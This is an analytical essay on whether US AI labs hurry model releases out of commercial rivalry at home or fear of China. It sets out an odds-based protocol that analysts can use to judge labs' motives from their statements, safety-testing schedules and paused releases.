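An executive who benefits from the China argument may also believe it. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that anxiety about losing to China leads people to accept selective evidence that confirms their fear. For example, people point to a few prominent researchers who returned to China, although 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. Qian also asked people in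 Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

People who agree on the size of the US lead can still disagree about what to do. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". The article puts the gap at about six and a half months but suggests that the United States may be able to slow down, because Chinese labs depend on American help to keep up.

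Whether a lab's fear of China is sincere matters less here than whether it affects what the lab does. Commercial interest might even produce a sincere fear, which then makes the lab hurry. In that case, both rivalries are causes, and removing the commercial one would gradually weaken the geopolitical one.

One test is to ask executives how large a lead they would need before accepting longer testing, then see what they do when the lead reaches that size. Their conduct would change if their belief depended on the size of the lead, but if they kept raising the number, the belief would look more like a convenience. Refusing to name a number is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how much time safety work will need.

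### Companies and the people inside them

Analysts should estimate the odds separately for each company. If the odds were 9 to 1 for domestic rivalry at one lab and 9 to 1 for state rivalry at another, averaging the two would give even odds, which would describe neither lab. Motives also differ within a company. A founder may fear Chinese power while investors want growth and researchers fear losing control of the technology. The decision-makers' motives are the ones that matter, so analysts should find out who set the launch date and who could have delayed it.

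Staff can influence a lab without making its decisions. Amodei, quoted by Thezvi, says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always took more interest in the practice. Competition for staff can therefore make labs more careful as well as faster.

Some leaders have motives that are neither commercial nor geopolitical. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he entered the field to speed up biomedical research and was working on AI's risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed. He also says Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not. An analyst who ignores such motives will have to attribute every sacrifice to fear of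 China or to public relations.

### How one race feeds the other

Competition at home pushes American labs to release better models sooner, and Chinese labs learn from their work. ChinaTalk lists ways of learning besides distillation, including published research, cheap use of the same training environments, and theft. This helps Chinese labs stay close to American ones, which makes the security argument for speed more persuasive.

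This makes it unclear which race some of the haste should be attributed to. Suppose that without domestic rivals a lab would spend three more months on testing, and another half month because Chinese labs would have less to copy and would fall further behind. Someone designing a domestic rule should attribute all three and a half months to domestic rivalry, because the rule could add that much testing time. But someone studying what the lab's managers worry about should attribute the last half month to China.

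### When companies know how others judge them

AI executives know that outsiders question their motives. Amodei wrote in his September essay that people had accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. Once companies know which statements persuade analysts, those statements lose value as evidence. Suppose a lab that feared China had an 80% chance of stressing security, and a purely commercial lab had a 40% chance. The lab that feared China would be twice as likely to stress security. If commercial labs learned to use the same language and their figure rose to 75%, it would be less than 1.1 times as likely.

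Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "this source said this", not as the claim itself, and asking how likely the source was to say it under each hypothesis. Old emails are useful because their writers could not have known about the test. Actions that require sacrifice are harder to fake than words, but a company can exaggerate the sacrifice. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during Anthropic's training delay and will make up for some of the lost time.

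### A protocol for analysts

**Before looking at the evidence**, the analyst should write down:

- one company and one decision, such as how long OpenAI tests a model before release
- the hypotheses, including mixed motives, overdetermination and concern about safety
- which models and dates count, and how long the event window is
- the ratio for each possible result, including finding nothing, with a second person choosing ratios independently
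- which reports share a source and will therefore count once

Every quarter, the analyst should collect launch dates and reported schedule changes, the length of each kind of safety test, new wording in the lab's conditions for slowing down, and its lobbying requests with their likely costs. The analyst should also collect the lab's statements to investors and officials about the same decision, and evidence of which rivals are taking customers, measured in more than one way. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models' share of text traffic on the developer platform Vercel rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August. It also reports that Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending, so traffic alone would have exaggerated the threat to Anthropic's revenue.

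The analyst then multiplies the previous quarter's odds by the ratios for the new evidence, without counting anything old again.

Unfinished commitments are especially useful because the analyst can choose the ratios before anyone knows the result. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has paused new frontier releases until it is better at detecting misuse. If it resumes within days of a launch by OpenAI or Google and reports no improvement in detection, that would be evidence of domestic rivalry. If it does the same after a Chinese launch, that would suggest Chinese competition mattered, though the reason could be lost sales. If Anthropic waits through both kinds of launch, neither rivalry was strong enough to end the pause.

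Analysts should also record at the start **what finding would reverse their judgement**. If they put the odds at 9 to 1 for domestic rivalry, reversing them would take evidence more than nine times as probable under state rivalry as under domestic rivalry. Internal records might provide it if they showed that a lab repeatedly cut its tests when it expected faster Chinese progress, even for products where no Chinese company could take its customers, but didn't cut them when American rivals were about to launch. If a lab fought for an exemption from a waiting period that bound every American lab, that would also count as evidence of state rivalry, provided that the lab wasn't at risk of losing sales to Chinese competitors.

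An analyst who favours state rivalry as the explanation should look for evidence against it. If Chinese labs stopped frontier development under a verifiable agreement, and an American lab still tested its models as briefly as before, it would be hard to argue that fear of China had been the main reason for the lab's haste.
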